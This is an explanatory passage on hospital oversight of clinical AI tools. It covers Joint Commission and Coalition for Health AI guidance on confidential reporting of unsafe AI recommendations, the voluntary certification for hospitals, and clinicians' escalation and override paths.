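One hospital may see too few cases to recognise a rare fault. If a tool misreads an unusual blood disorder twice a year in each of 50 hospitals, each hospital sees only two refusals, while an organisation that collects them all sees 100. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, confidential reports with identities removed, for instance through Patient Safety Organizations, which are federally listed bodies that collect them. They also want hospitals to treat an unsafe AI recommendation as a patient safety event even if it was only a near miss, which would include a dangerous recommendation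 that a clinician correctly refused.

Hospitals do not have to do any of this. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the guidance, notes that the Joint Commission had not yet made the guidance part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. According to the commentary, the guidance will probably affect liability for now, and many hospitals may be unable to meet it yet.

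The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certificate covers areas including governance and monitoring, but does not certify individual AI products. The Coalition has published more detailed playbooks. Slides about them on the website of CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, tell organisations to "define escalation and override paths". A nurse whose hospital has the certificate should still ask who reads her refusals and whether those readers can suspend the tool.
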